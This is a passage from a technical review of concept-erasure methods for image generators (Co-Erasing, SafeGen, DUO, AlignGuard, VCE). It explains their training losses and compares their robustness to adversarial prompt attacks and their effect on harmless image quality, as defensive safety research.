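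MACE had little room for improvement on Ring-A-Bell. Adding pictures made little difference to erasing celebrities, the task MACE was designed for. With 100 celebrities erased, adding pictures reduced the share of generated images in which a classifier recognised those celebrities from 4.52% to 3.14%. Recognition of other celebrities fell from 85.11% to 83.88%.

The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because another table by Li and colleagues gives different numbers for the same comparison on I2P, with 80 detections for ESD and 13 for Co-Erasing. Both sets of counts show a reduction of more than 80%.

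### Retests by other groups

Two other groups have compared Co-Erasing with ESD on nudity, using the same attack. Both found a much smaller advantage.

| Source | Base model | NudeNet threshold | ESD attack success, % | Co-Erasing attack success, % | FID, ESD → Co-Erasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.75 | 76.05 | 16.96 | 18.18 → 18.77 |
| *Beyond Text Prompts* | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.6 | 71 | 56 | 31.02 → 36.64 |
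| Chen and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.5 | 76.05 | 70.65 | 18.18 → 18.96 |

Both groups were promoting methods of their own, so they had little reason to tune Co-Erasing carefully. They also measured nudity differently. A lower threshold makes NudeNet flag more images, and *Beyond Text Prompts* counted bare bellies, feet and armpits as nudity. This could hurt Co-Erasing's results in particular if its images tend to show partly dressed people. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that NudeNet often flags censored or non-explicit pictures, so it used a vision-language model instead. Chen and colleagues' figures for ESD match Li and colleagues' to the second decimal. Chen and colleagues probably took the figures from earlier work, in which case their comparison mixes two test set-ups.

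Even with these allowances, 17% to 71% is a very wide range for the same method, and the low figure should not be taken at face value. The results for objects held up better. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, pictures cut the attack success rate from 76% to 12% for churches and from 64% to 18% for tench. For Van Gogh's style, the rate rose slightly, from 16% to 20%. FID was 2.5 to 5.6 points worse than ESD's on all four concepts, a larger decline than Li and colleagues reported.

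*Beyond Text Prompts* also reports an approximate test of whether pictures add anything to a broad verbal definition, with "gun" as the concept. When ESD and Co-Erasing used the same large set of prompts, the attack succeeded 20% of the time against ESD and 8% against Co-Erasing, which also uses pictures. Pictures can thus help even when the prompts are broad, at least for one object with a distinctive shape.

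Chen and colleagues' ablation is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' tests, in which training on pictures alone worked well. Chen and colleagues' unedited model produced nudity in 91% of images on simple prompts. Training on a word reduced this to 48%, and training on a word with pictures reduced it to 32%, but training on pictures alone left it at 90%. Unlike Li and colleagues, they also pull the model towards safe pictures, which may weaken the erasure. Still, their result is consistent with the correction learned from pictures failing to carry over to text prompts, and it suggests that this transfer depends on details of the training.

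The benefit may not extend to every kind of unsafe content either. Li and colleagues reported tests on nudity, artistic styles, objects and portraits, but none on violence. Violence covers blood, weapons and fighting, which look different, so a couple of hundred pictures generated from one phrase may represent it poorly. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, argue that reducing a broad category to a single text embedding loses too much information. Their method splits each category into narrower groups, such as nudity, explicit acts and suggestive poses, and gives each group its own example pictures and safe alternatives.

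All of these comparisons use early versions of Stable Diffusion, and Co-Erasing's picture branch relies on the separate cross-attention layers in those models. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux lack these layers, so a developer would need another way to feed in the pictures, and the balance between robustness and image quality could be different.

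## Training the image-only layers on censored pictures

Co-Erasing uses words both to generate its pictures and to refine them. SafeGen, which appeared a year earlier, uses no words in training. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 1.4 on explicit images and censored copies of them, so that when a nude figure starts to form, the model finishes the picture as if a mosaic covered the exposed parts. Li and colleagues (a different group from Co-Erasing's) call the method text-agnostic. They justify it with the coverage argument and the claim that nude images look much alike.

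### What the training uses

The training set has only 100 triplets. Each contains a pornographic image, a copy that a neural network has censored with a mosaic, and an everyday photo of people from a public dataset. The everyday photo is unrelated to the other two and is included to preserve the model's ability to draw ordinary people. Each mosaic block is one twenty-fifth of the image's width and height, or about 20 pixels across in a 512-pixel picture.

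"Nudity" here therefore means whatever the censoring network covers in those 100 images. Li and colleagues used automatic tools so that nobody on the team had to look at explicit material, and presumably nobody corrected the network's mistakes.

Training runs for 1,000 steps, always with an empty prompt, and changes only the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values in the self-attention layers. Li and colleagues chose these layers over the convolutional ones because self-attention compares every position with every other, which should help locate a body, while convolution compares neighbouring positions. They report that editing self-attention alone worked better than editing all the layers that do not read text.

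### The two losses

In ordinary training, the network learns to estimate the noise in a noisy latent. SafeGen changes the training target for nude images so that removing the estimated noise leaves the censored image instead of the original.

Li and colleagues describe noising as simple addition, in which a noisy latent is the clean latent plus noise. The program adds the same noise to the nude image and its censored copy, and sets this target for the network when it sees the noisy nude latent:

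target = noise + (noisy nude − noisy censored)

Because the noise is the same in both, it cancels in the subtraction:

target = noise + (clean nude − clean censored)

Suppose one number in the latent is 1.0 for the nude image and 0.4 for the censored copy, and the noise is 0.5. Adding the noise gives 1.5 and 0.9, which still differ by 0.6. The target is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and subtracting it from 1.5 leaves 0.4, the censored value. Outside the mosaic, the two latents are nearly identical and the target is just the noise, as in ordinary training.

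With different noise on the censored copy, say −0.2, its noisy value would be 0.2. The first formula would then give 0.5 + 1.3 = 1.8, and subtracting that from 1.5 would leave −0.3, which matches neither image. (The program could also subtract the clean latents directly, so the shared noise is a convenience and not essential to the idea.)

This derivation simplifies how diffusion models work, because the standard process also shrinks the picture as it adds noise. Under the standard mixture, √α × clean value + √(1 − α) × noise, the exact target would be

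noise + √(α / (1 − α)) × (clean nude − clean censored)

At α = 0.64, the same example gives a noisy nude value of 1.1 and an exact target of 0.5 + (0.8 / 0.6) × 0.6 = 1.3. SafeGen's formula, applied directly to latents noised this way, gives only 0.98. That implies a clean value of 0.64, a little over halfway from the nude value to the censored one, so the formula moves the model toward the censored picture but may not move it far enough.

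The second loss applies to the everyday photos. The target is simply the noise that the program added, so this part is ordinary diffusion training with an empty caption. The total is

0.1 × censoring loss + 0.9 × preservation loss

In the preprint, both losses appear as plain differences. Training must penalise the size of each difference, probably by squaring it, because otherwise the loss could fall without limit.

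The low weight on censoring seems well chosen. When Li and colleagues raised it in steps from 0.1 to 0.5, the removal rate varied between 92.3% and 98.6% with no clear trend, while harmless images got worse, with LPIPS rising from 0.789 to 0.839 and CLIP score falling from 24.60 to 23.87.

### Why training without a prompt affects prompts

SafeGen trains the model only with an empty prompt, even though users type their own. Li and colleagues explain that guided generation computes an unconditional prediction at every step, whatever the prompt, so changing that prediction affects every image. When they altered the unconditional process but kept the text embedding the same, the resulting images were hard to interpret and no longer matched the prompt.

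This shows that the unconditional prediction matters. It does not show that training it to censor will make the final image censored, and the guidance formula gives a reason for doubt. At a scale of 7.5, the formula is the same as

combined prediction = 7.5 × conditional − 6.5 × unconditional

The unconditional prediction has a negative weight in the combined prediction, so changing it alone moves the combined prediction in the opposite direction. In the earlier example, predictions of 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it combined to 0.95. Suppose training on censored pictures raises the unconditional prediction by 0.05.

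| Change in conditional prediction | Combined prediction | Change from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | −0.325 |
| +0.02 | 0.775 | −0.175 |
| +0.05 | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The combined prediction moves in the trained direction only if the conditional prediction shifts at least 87% as far as the unconditional one (6.5 / 7.5). SafeGen must therefore change the conditional prediction too to produce a properly censored picture. This is plausible because both predictions use the same self-attention weights. The combined prediction may instead move in the wrong direction and spoil the image, which a nudity detector would count as a success.

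The conditional prediction still passes through the cross-attention layers, which SafeGen leaves unchanged. These layers add information from the prompt to the features that later self-attention layers receive, but SafeGen's training covered only features produced with an empty prompt. A prompt that leads to unusual features could therefore weaken the censoring. The weights no longer depend on any list of words, but only tests can show whether they respond the same way to every wording.

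### Results on explicit prompts

Li and colleagues tested SafeGen on three collections of prompts meant to produce sexual images:

- 931 sexual prompts from I2P, which people had written and shared online.
- 400 prompts from SneakyPrompt, an automated attack that searches for wording that gets past safety measures. One version uses real words and the other invented ones.
- NSFW-56k, a set of 56,000 captions that an image-captioning model wrote for pornographic pictures.

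The eight baselines were the unedited model, its standard safety filter, Stable Diffusion 2.1 (whose developers retrained it on filtered data), ESD, and SLD at four strengths. The table gives the stronger baselines' removal rates, in per cent, from the April 2024 preprint.

| Prompts | SafeGen | ESD | SLD (Max) | Safety filter | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt, real words | 97.8 | 80.3 | 72.7 | 67.9 | 58.8 |
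| SneakyPrompt, invented words | 97.6 | 80.6 | 69.3 | 67.1 | 45.9 |
| I2P, sexual | 91.6 | 59.7 | 75.2 | 70.8 | 43.8 |
| NSFW-56k | 99.1 | 67.6 | 60.7 | 70.0 | 57.0 |

SafeGen scores far higher than the other methods on every prompt set. It does almost equally well against real and invented words, as expected of a method that defines unsafe content visually. Its lowest score is on I2P, which includes many requests for artistic styles, and its highest is on captions of pornographic pictures, the kind of pictures it trained on. That pattern fits the worry that example pictures cover some styles better than others, although the prompt sets also differ in other ways.

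On NSFW-56k, the number of detected body parts fell from 6,403 to 58. If every caption produced an image, the unedited model averaged only about one detection per nine images, so either most captions produced mild images or the test used a sample. The conference version of the paper, which Li and colleagues presented in October 2024, gives 99.4% as its headline figure.

The table probably overstates what the image-only edit achieves alone. Li and colleagues also combined SafeGen with text-based methods and tested the combinations on the SneakyPrompt prompts with real words. For the explicit prompts, a lower CLIP score means the image resembles the request less.

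| Method | Removal rate, % | CLIP score, explicit prompts | LPIPS, harmless prompts | CLIP score, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen alone | 91.7 | 17.79 | 0.805 | 24.33 |
| SafeGen + SLD (Weak) | 94.7 | 17.84 | 0.787 | 24.33 |
| SafeGen + SLD (Medium) | 95.6 | 17.16 | 0.790 | 23.77 |
| SafeGen + SLD (Strong) | 97.1 | 16.83 | 0.794 | 23.29 |
| SafeGen + SLD (Max) | 97.8 | 16.75 | 0.802 | 22.85 |
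| SafeGen + ESD | 95.7 | 19.93 | 0.795 | 24.12 |

SafeGen alone scores 91.7% in the combination test, but the main results list 97.8% for it on the same type of prompts, which is the figure for SafeGen with SLD (Max). The combination test used a sample of 200 prompts with three images each, which might explain a difference, but only SafeGen's removal rate changes. The rates for ESD, SLD (Max), Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the safety filter are identical in both sets of results. In the main results, SafeGen's CLIP score on these prompts (16.83) also matches that of SafeGen with SLD (Strong), and its LPIPS on harmless prompts (0.787) matches that of SafeGen with SLD (Weak).

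The main results most likely describe SafeGen together with SLD, perhaps at different strengths for different measures, though there could be a copying error. If they do describe the combination, the image-only edit alone beats ESD on these prompts by 11 points, not 17, and leaves nearly four times as many exposed parts (8.3% instead of the 2.2% in the main results). That would still be a good result. Differences of a few points mean little, since changing only the number of denoising steps moved the removal rate between 90.3% and 98.6%.

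Results from combining SafeGen with text-based methods also suggest that text-based and image-based methods address different failures, as in the Co-Erasing ablations. Adding ESD to SafeGen raised removal by 4 points and lowered the CLIP score on harmless prompts by only 0.21. Adding SLD (Max) raised removal by 6 points and lowered the CLIP score by 1.48.

### Is it the pictures or the layers?

SafeGen differs from ESD in at least two ways: it uses pictures instead of a word, and it edits only self-attention. The comparison cannot show how much each difference matters, and other researchers disagree about the importance of the choice of layers. Bui and colleagues found that editing the layers outside cross-attention removed nudity significantly better than editing cross-attention alone, which supports the choice Gandikota and colleagues made for nudity. But *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion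 Models with Human Feedback Inversion*, a 2024 paper on a rival training rule, reports that editing only cross-attention can also reduce nudity considerably, and concludes that training the other layers is unnecessary.

It is also unclear which version of ESD Li and colleagues used as the baseline. They describe ESD as an edit to cross-attention, but the settings they list (the word "nudity", 1,000 epochs and a learning rate of 0.00001) are the ones Gandikota and colleagues give for the version that edits everything except cross-attention. If Li and colleagues ran that version, both methods changed image layers, and more of SafeGen's advantage probably comes from its censored training pictures. A cleaner test would train the self-attention layers with ESD's word-based rule, or train cross-attention on the censored pictures.

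### Results on harmless prompts

For harmless images, Li and colleagues used 25,000 captions of 5,000 everyday photographs from COCO, a standard collection.

| Method | CLIP score | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 24.56 | 0.782 | 20.05 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 24.53 | 0.777 | 18.27 |
| ESD | 23.97 | 0.788 | 20.36 |
| SLD (Weak) | 24.57 | 0.783 | 20.24 |
| SLD (Max) | 23.03 | 0.801 | 27.57 |
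| SafeGen | 24.33 | 0.787 | 20.31 |

SafeGen's scores are close to those of the unedited model and far better than those of SLD at full strength. Its advantage over ESD is small and lies almost entirely in the CLIP score. LPIPS is not very informative here because it compares each generated image with the real photograph that the caption describes, and even the unedited model's images look very different from those photographs. Everyday captions also rarely describe swimwear, classical sculpture or medical illustration, which an edit against nudity is most likely to damage.

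The preprint included no user study because Li and colleagues did not want to show participants explicit material. They relied on NudeNet and some manual checking instead. The conference version adds large-scale user studies, which they cite as evidence that the method removes sexual content and produces harmless images of good quality.

### Censored-looking output and other limits

SafeGen learns to produce a mosaic, so even a successful result can be an image that nobody would want. *PromptSafe* (2025), which presents a competing method, criticizes "semantically void or vague outputs". SafeGen's own results also show a drop in CLIP score on the NSFW-56k captions, from 26.61 to 17.16, compared with a score of 24.59 for ESD. Those captions describe people and rooms as well as nudity, so a drop that large suggests that SafeGen often loses some of the harmless content too.

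Adding ESD to SafeGen raised the CLIP score on explicit prompts from 17.79 to 19.93, even though the combination removed more exposed body parts. The higher score may be an improvement here, because Li and colleagues observe that ESD and SLD tend to cover bodies with clothes, which leaves a recognisable person in the picture. In the conference version, they acknowledge that SafeGen can censor too much and therefore suggest combining it with text-based methods.

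A removal rate based on exposed body parts cannot measure this problem, because it counts an unrecognisable image as a success. Some newer tests do measure it. Kil and colleagues sort the results of unsafe prompts into safe images, unsafe images and images with no recognisable person, and count the last group as failures. On one set of adversarial prompts, SAFREE's results were 87.3% safe, 4.9% unsafe and 7.7% without a recognisable person.

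The count also depends heavily on the detector. Farashah and colleagues found that NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the images that an unedited FLUX.1-dev produced from MMA-Diffusion prompts, while LlavaGuard flagged 11.50%. SafeGen's training also hides the body parts that a detector checks for, so an obviously sexual scene with a mosaic over those parts could count as fully cleaned.

Other groups have retested SafeGen with mixed results. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) reported 93% removal overall, but Han and Li found 405 exposed body parts remaining on the full I2P set, compared with 85 for the text-based SAFREE.

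Finally, SafeGen addresses only nudity, which suits the method because it occupies a definite area of the picture that an existing tool can find and cover. Violence is more varied, and a hateful image may contain nothing that a mosaic could hide. Even for nudity, Li and colleagues note that cultures differ on what counts as explicit. A developer who disagreed with the censoring tool would need new triplets and another round of training. It is easier to change what the model learns to produce in place of nudity, and DUO uses an ordinary, harmless version of the same scene instead of a mosaic.

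## Training on pairs of unsafe and safe images

Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), which Park and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model to prefer a harmless picture over an unsafe picture of the same scene. For nudity, the harmless picture shows the person clothed.

### Building the safe picture

The safe picture should differ from the unsafe one only in the unsafe content. Otherwise the model may also get worse at drawing the harmless things in the unsafe picture, such as a woman or a forest.

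Changing a word in the prompt is an unreliable way to get such a picture, because the person and the background often change too. Park and colleagues instead use SDEdit, an image-editing technique:

1. The model generates an unsafe image from a one-word prompt.
2. The program adds noise to the image, stopping three-quarters of the way through the noise schedule. This destroys the detail but leaves the rough layout.
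3. The model removes the noise again, steering toward the word "dressed" and away from the original word, with a guidance scale of 7.5.

The noise must be strong enough to remove the nudity but not so strong that the scene is lost. The amount may not need careful tuning, though. In *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026) built pairs the same way with different amounts of noise and found only marginal differences in the results.

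For nudity, Park and colleagues made 256 pairs. They checked the images with NudeNet and regenerated them if it found no nudity in the unsafe image or some in the safe one. In DUO, "nudity" therefore means whatever Stable Diffusion generates from one word and NudeNet detects. NudeNet also scored the tests, so a kind of nudity it misses could be absent from both the training pairs and the count of failures.

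Training needs few pairs. Robustness to Ring-A-Bell improved as the researchers increased the number from 1 to about 64, then levelled off through 1,024. Later pairs probably add little variety because every unsafe image comes from the same word, so more varied images might still help.

### Training the model to prefer it

DUO trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that developers first used to train language models on people's choices between two answers. It assumes that each output has a reward, and that the rewards determine how likely a person is to prefer one output to another:

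probability of preferring the safe image = σ(reward of safe image − reward of unsafe image)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. DPO computes the reward from how much more probable an output is under the trained model than under the original model, so it needs no separate reward model. Diffusion models cannot easily compute the probability of an image, so a version called Diffusion-DPO uses the error in the noise estimate instead, treating a lower error on an image as a higher probability of generating it.

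At each step, the program adds noise to both images of a pair. A frozen copy of the original model and the copy in training each estimate that noise, and the program computes their squared errors:

safe change = trained model's error on the safe image − original model's error on it

unsafe change = trained model's error on the unsafe image − original model's error on it

loss = −log σ(−β × (safe change − unsafe change))

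Suppose β is 100 and the original model's error is 0.10 on both images.

| Trained model | Error on safe image | Error on unsafe image | Safe change − unsafe change | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Better on safe, worse on unsafe | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.04 | 0.018 |
| Worse on safe, better on unsafe | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 2.127 |
| Worse on both | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.04 | 0.018 |

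The setting β controls how far the model moves from the original. At β = 500, a difference of only −0.008 would reduce the loss to 0.018, so training would stop changing the model much sooner. Lower values of β therefore give stronger edits.

The formula in the DUO paper has a plus sign where it should subtract the original model's error on the unsafe image. The paper's explanation of the formula uses a minus, as does the version in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025). With a plus, the difference in the first row would be −0.20 and the loss would be almost zero before training began, so the model would learn very little.

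### Protecting everything else

The last row of the example shows a weakness of this loss. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so a model can lower it by getting worse at both images, as long as it gets worse by more on the unsafe one. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary Diffusion-DPO can raise the error on both. To counter this, the method weakens the push away from the rejected image when that push conflicts with learning the preferred one.

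Park and colleagues add a penalty instead:

penalty = λ × ‖original model's estimate at pure noise − trained model's estimate at pure noise‖²

The setting λ is the weight of the penalty. (The full loss in the paper subtracts the penalty, which would reward the changes it is meant to prevent. It has to be added.)

The penalty applies only at pure noise because no trace of an unsafe picture remains there. If it also applied to partly noised unsafe images, it would train the model to keep the estimates that the rest of the loss is meant to change. In an ablation at low β, everyday images became unrecognisable without the penalty but stayed plausible with it. Safety was similar in both cases.

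Patel and colleagues independently compared plain Diffusion-DPO and DUO by training DreamShaper-V8-LCM, a relative of Stable Diffusion that generates an image in a few steps, on the same pairs with each method. They then counted exposed body parts in images generated from six sets of prompts. There were 3,120 detections with the unedited model, 260 after plain Diffusion-DPO and 301 after DUO. DUO changed harmless images less, with an LPIPS of 0.054 compared with 0.077 for plain Diffusion-DPO, so its penalty seems to work as intended while making the model slightly less safe than plain Diffusion-DPO does.

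DUO also leaves the cross-attention layers untrained. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and trains small additional matrices, and adds these only to other layers. Patel and colleagues explain that this kind of training on image pairs evaluates both images under the prompt that produced the unsafe one. In DUO's nudity set, that prompt is always the same word, so the edit could come to depend on that word. Leaving cross-attention untrained makes this less likely but still possible, because the other layers receive traces of the prompt, as they do in SafeGen.

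### Results for nudity

Park and colleagues compared DUO with ESD, UCE and SPM on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SPM trains very small adapters to erase a concept given in words. They measured the defence success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts that produce no detected nudity, or 100% minus the attack success rate.

Two of the attacks, Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt, change the wording of prompts without access to the diffusion model. The third, Concept Inversion, is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has the model's weights. The attacker searches for a new input embedding, so the attack isn't limited to existing words.

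DUO's defence success rate was close to 90% against all three, while its harmless images changed about as little as SPM's. DUO also offered the best trade-off against UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack in the Co-Erasing tests. FID on everyday captions barely moved from the unedited model's 13.52:

| Method | FID after erasing nudity | FID after erasing violence |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.07 | 16.87 |
| UCE | 13.95 | 14.04 |
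| SPM | 14.05 | 13.53 |
| DUO, weaker setting | 13.65 | 13.37 |
| DUO, stronger setting | 13.59 | 18.28 |

For nudity, the researchers recommend the weaker setting, β = 500, against attackers who don't have the model's weights, and the stronger setting, β = 250, against white-box attacks.

The white-box result is less impressive than the rate suggests because corrupted images count as successes, as in the SafeGen tests. Under Concept Inversion, the edited model often avoided nudity by producing completely corrupted images. Park and colleagues found it hard to block this attack reliably unless the output no longer resembled a normal image. The pairs are supposed to teach the model to draw the safe version of a scene, but it evidently did not do so under this attack.

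In a smaller test, Park and colleagues applied DUO to Stable Diffusion 3. It removed nudity, and FID improved slightly, from 21.83 to 21.26 or 20.49 depending on the setting. Stable Diffusion 3 has no separate cross-attention layers, so DUO does not seem to depend entirely on leaving those layers untrained.

Retests by Patel and colleagues broadly support the nudity results. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DUO cut the number of exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts from 291 to 21, and the CLIP score on harmless prompts fell only from 31.7 to 31.3. In their larger test on DreamShaper-V8-LCM, the result varied with the prompts. That test used the version of ESD that edits the layers outside cross-attention.

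| Prompt set | Unedited model | ESD | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 744 | 129 | 12 |
| Prompting4Debugging | 256 | 113 | 9 |
| MMA-Diffusion, adversarial | 968 | 123 | 151 |
| MMA-Diffusion, sanitised | 824 | 141 | 115 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 227 | 139 | 13 |
| SneakyPrompt | 101 | 3 | 1 |

DUO left far fewer detections than ESD on three of the sets and changed harmless images much less (an LPIPS of 0.054 compared with 0.274). This is good evidence for training on pairs. But DUO removed 98% of detections on I2P and only 84% on the adversarial MMA-Diffusion prompts, where ESD did slightly better. An edit that didn't depend on wording at all should work about equally well on every set. The sets also contain prompts for different pictures, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

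The type of model may explain some of it too. Few-step models such as this one produce an image in two to eight steps, and Patel and colleagues argue that with so few steps, the error in the noise estimate is a poor guide to the finished image. Their method, CePU, compares the model's estimates of the finished image at two neighbouring noise levels. CePU left 130 detections in total and DUO left 301, but CePU's LPIPS was higher, at 0.083. On another few-step model, SD-Turbo, CePU left 6 of 876 detections and DUO left 98, and the two methods changed harmless images by similar amounts.

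The same researchers found that using pairs to erase one celebrity's face also made the model much worse at generating other celebrities. After DUO erased Angelina Jolie from DreamShaper-V8-LCM, a classifier no longer recognised her in any image, but its recognition rate for images of four other actors fell from 68% to 26%. With CePU, the rate was 55%. The safe pictures in these pairs showed an unnamed woman, so the model may have learned to replace famous faces in general with anonymous ones.

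### Why violence is harder

Park and colleagues could not remove violence well with a single edit. They split violence into blood, suffering, guns and horror, generated 64 image pairs for each, trained four sets of LoRA matrices and merged them. Training was still less stable than for nudity, and defence success rates were generally lower.

The trade-off is also sharper in the FID scores. FID was 13.37 at β = 1,000, slightly better than the unedited model's score, but rose to 18.28 at β = 500, worse than for any of the methods that define unsafe content in words. For nudity, the same change in β barely affected FID.

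Violence is harder to show in a pair than nudity because the parts of a violent scene, such as a kitchen knife, are often harmless by themselves. Clothing a naked person changes a limited area and leaves the rest of the scene intact, but "suffering" has a less obvious safe counterpart. DUO uses a man enjoying himself, which changes his expression and probably his posture and the mood of the picture. For horror, the safe prompt is "comfort". The two pictures in such pairs differ in many ways, and the model may unlearn features that have nothing to do with violence.

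The training pictures also cover a narrow range of scenes. The prompts for blood, suffering and guns all describe one man, so few pictures show fights, crowds or injured women. The test, however, was very broad. GPT-4o judged whether each picture might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety, so a frightening picture without blood or weapons could count as a failure.

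Park and colleagues checked whether erasing violence also affected harmless look-alikes by comparing pictures of ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam with those from the original model. For one of these foods, LPIPS was 0.18 and 0.28 at DUO's two settings, 0.11 for SPM and 0.58 for ESD. DUO thus changed pictures of that food less than ESD did but more than SPM, the best word-defined method. They acknowledge that DUO can affect harmless things that look very similar to the target, and suggest adding such things to the pairs.

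### Many categories at once

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the best-documented successor to DUO, extends the idea of splitting a concept into parts. It covers 723 concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity.

A language model wrote an unsafe prompt for a concept and then made it safe with as few changes as possible, and the image model generated an image from each prompt. Park and colleagues rejected this approach because other details of the image tend to change, but it is easy to repeat on a large scale. It produced 23,690 pairs of prompts, 15,690 of them for training.

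AlignGuard applies the DPO loss twice, training the model to prefer the safe image both when the prompt is unsafe and when it is safe. Without the safe-prompt part, 16% of images were unsafe instead of 7%, and harmless images had worse FID and CLIP scores.

Liu and colleagues trained a separate set of LoRA matrices, or "expert", for each category. To merge the experts, they ran 100 unsafe prompts through each one and, for each unit in the matrices, kept the version from the expert that most often had the strongest response. The merged expert left 7% of images unsafe. A single expert trained on all the categories left about 20% unsafe, based on the figures for each category, although the paper gives the average as 16%.

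The table shows the percentage of Stable Diffusion 1.5 images that NudeNet or Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, flagged as unsafe. The researchers generated the adversarial prompts from their own test prompts.

| Prompts | Unedited | ESD | AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same dataset | 51 | 22 | 7 |
| I2P | 36 | 25 | 11 |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52 | 21 | 16 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 67 | 43 | 12 |
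| MMA-Diffusion | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| SneakyPrompt | 57 | 21 | 9 |
| Prompting4Debugging | 48 | 23 | 7 |

I2P and Unsafe Diffusion are the fairest tests of how the methods handle new wording, because people wrote those prompts independently of the training data. AlignGuard did better than ESD on both, but by only 5 points on Unsafe Diffusion. The comparison also gives little evidence about whether training on images works better than training on words. ESD collapsed when used to erase all 723 concepts, so it was given only the seven category names, while AlignGuard had thousands of image pairs.

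Training made harmless images slightly worse on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where FID rose from 69.77 to 70.96 and CLIP score fell from 33.52 to 32.32. (These FID scores are high partly because the test used only 3,000 captions.) On the larger SDXL, FID rose more, from 68.90 to 75.20.

Violence was again the most difficult category. The merged edit left 9% of images unsafe on violent prompts, down from 54%, compared with 7% on sexual prompts and 4% on prompts about illegal activity. The violence expert alone left 16%, so the other experts evidently helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that categories share visual features, such as the blood that appears in pictures of both violence and self-harm. That may not fully explain the results, since the hate expert reduced sexual content more than the sexual expert did (to 11% instead of 16%). Each expert may partly learn to produce calmer pictures from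 disturbing requests of any kind.

One ablation supports DUO's use of an ordinary picture as the safe image in each pair. With that picture, 7% of outputs remained unsafe. When a plain black image replaced it, 21% remained unsafe and FID rose to 85.38. Using the unsafe image with a warning sign placed over it left 16% unsafe, though FID and CLIP scores on harmless prompts were slightly better than with the ordinary picture.

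The evidence that more pairs help is weaker. Training on all the data left 7% of images unsafe, but training on 10% of it left 10% unsafe, which was better than training on 25% (16% unsafe) or 50% (17% unsafe). Training on all the data did give a much higher CLIP score on harmless prompts, 32.32 compared with about 27 for the smaller sets.

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) scores images that the model generates during training, instead of relying on a fixed set of pairs. It measures their safety using a direction in CLIP's embedding space, and reports better results than methods that train on a fixed dataset.

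### Pairs for a model without diffusion

Some image generators do not use diffusion. LlamaGen, for example, is autoregressive. It builds an image as a sequence of tokens, each representing a small patch, and predicts each token from the prompt and the earlier tokens. Many erasure methods cannot be applied to it directly because it has no cross-attention layers and no noisy latent of the whole image.

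*VCE* (Visual Contrast Exploitation; Han, Gong and colleagues, 2025) adapted preference training to LlamaGen. LlamaGen has no noising process to run partway, so VCE uses captions to make its pairs. LlamaGen generates an unsafe image, a vision-language model writes a caption that leaves out anything unsafe, and LlamaGen generates a new image from that caption. The method uses 800 such pairs for each concept. The two images share the content mentioned in the caption but not necessarily the layout, so they match less closely than DUO's.

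Han and colleagues argue that DUO's editing suits local changes but works poorly for artistic styles, because a style affects the whole picture. Patel and colleagues point out that objects are also hard to pair because they have no natural safe counterpart. It is unclear, for example, what should replace a church. For objects, they therefore dropped the preferred picture, trained only on the rejected one, and added a term to protect other content.

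An autoregressive model gives a probability for each token, so VCE can use the original DPO loss without the noise-error approximation. However, training with this loss collapsed. The loss sums the changes in log-probability over all tokens, so small changes can produce a large total. In an image of 256 tokens, a change of 0.01 per token adds up to 2.56. VCE uses the average instead, which in this example is 0.01. If both images have the same number of tokens, averaging is equivalent to using the original loss with a smaller β, so careful tuning of β might also have prevented the collapse.

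VCE also drops random tokens from the prompt during training. When the word for the unsafe concept is missing, the model has to rely on the difference between the pictures. This addresses the risk that an edit trained on pictures comes to depend on their captions, but there is little evidence that it helps. Han and colleagues tested it when erasing two artists' styles, but not when erasing nudity. They used a score that rises as the erased style disappears and other styles remain. Dropping tokens raised the score from 5.94 to 6.40 for Rembrandt and from 2.80 to 2.84 for Andy Warhol.

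A better-supported finding is that, in these tests, the matched safe images mainly protected other content and did little to strengthen erasure. When the researchers replaced them with images from an empty prompt, the edit removed Rembrandt's style more thoroughly, but the CLIP score for other styles fell from 26.85 to 24.58. For Warhol, removal was about the same, and the score for other styles fell from 26.92 to 25.18.

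The nudity test used the I2P prompts and counted detections by NudeNet. The unedited LlamaGen produced 269 detections. VCE reduced this to 46, and the best baseline, CRE, reduced it to 47. CRE comes from diffusion research and edits a model's internal representations during generation.

| Detected parts | Unedited LlamaGen | CRE | VCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 67 | 34 | 5 |
| Genitals | 12 | 3 | 1 |
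| Male breasts | 22 | 1 | 5 |
| Other parts | 168 | 9 | 35 |
| Total | 269 | 47 | 46 |

(The "other parts" figure for the unedited model follows from the total, because the number in the paper appears to have lost a digit.)

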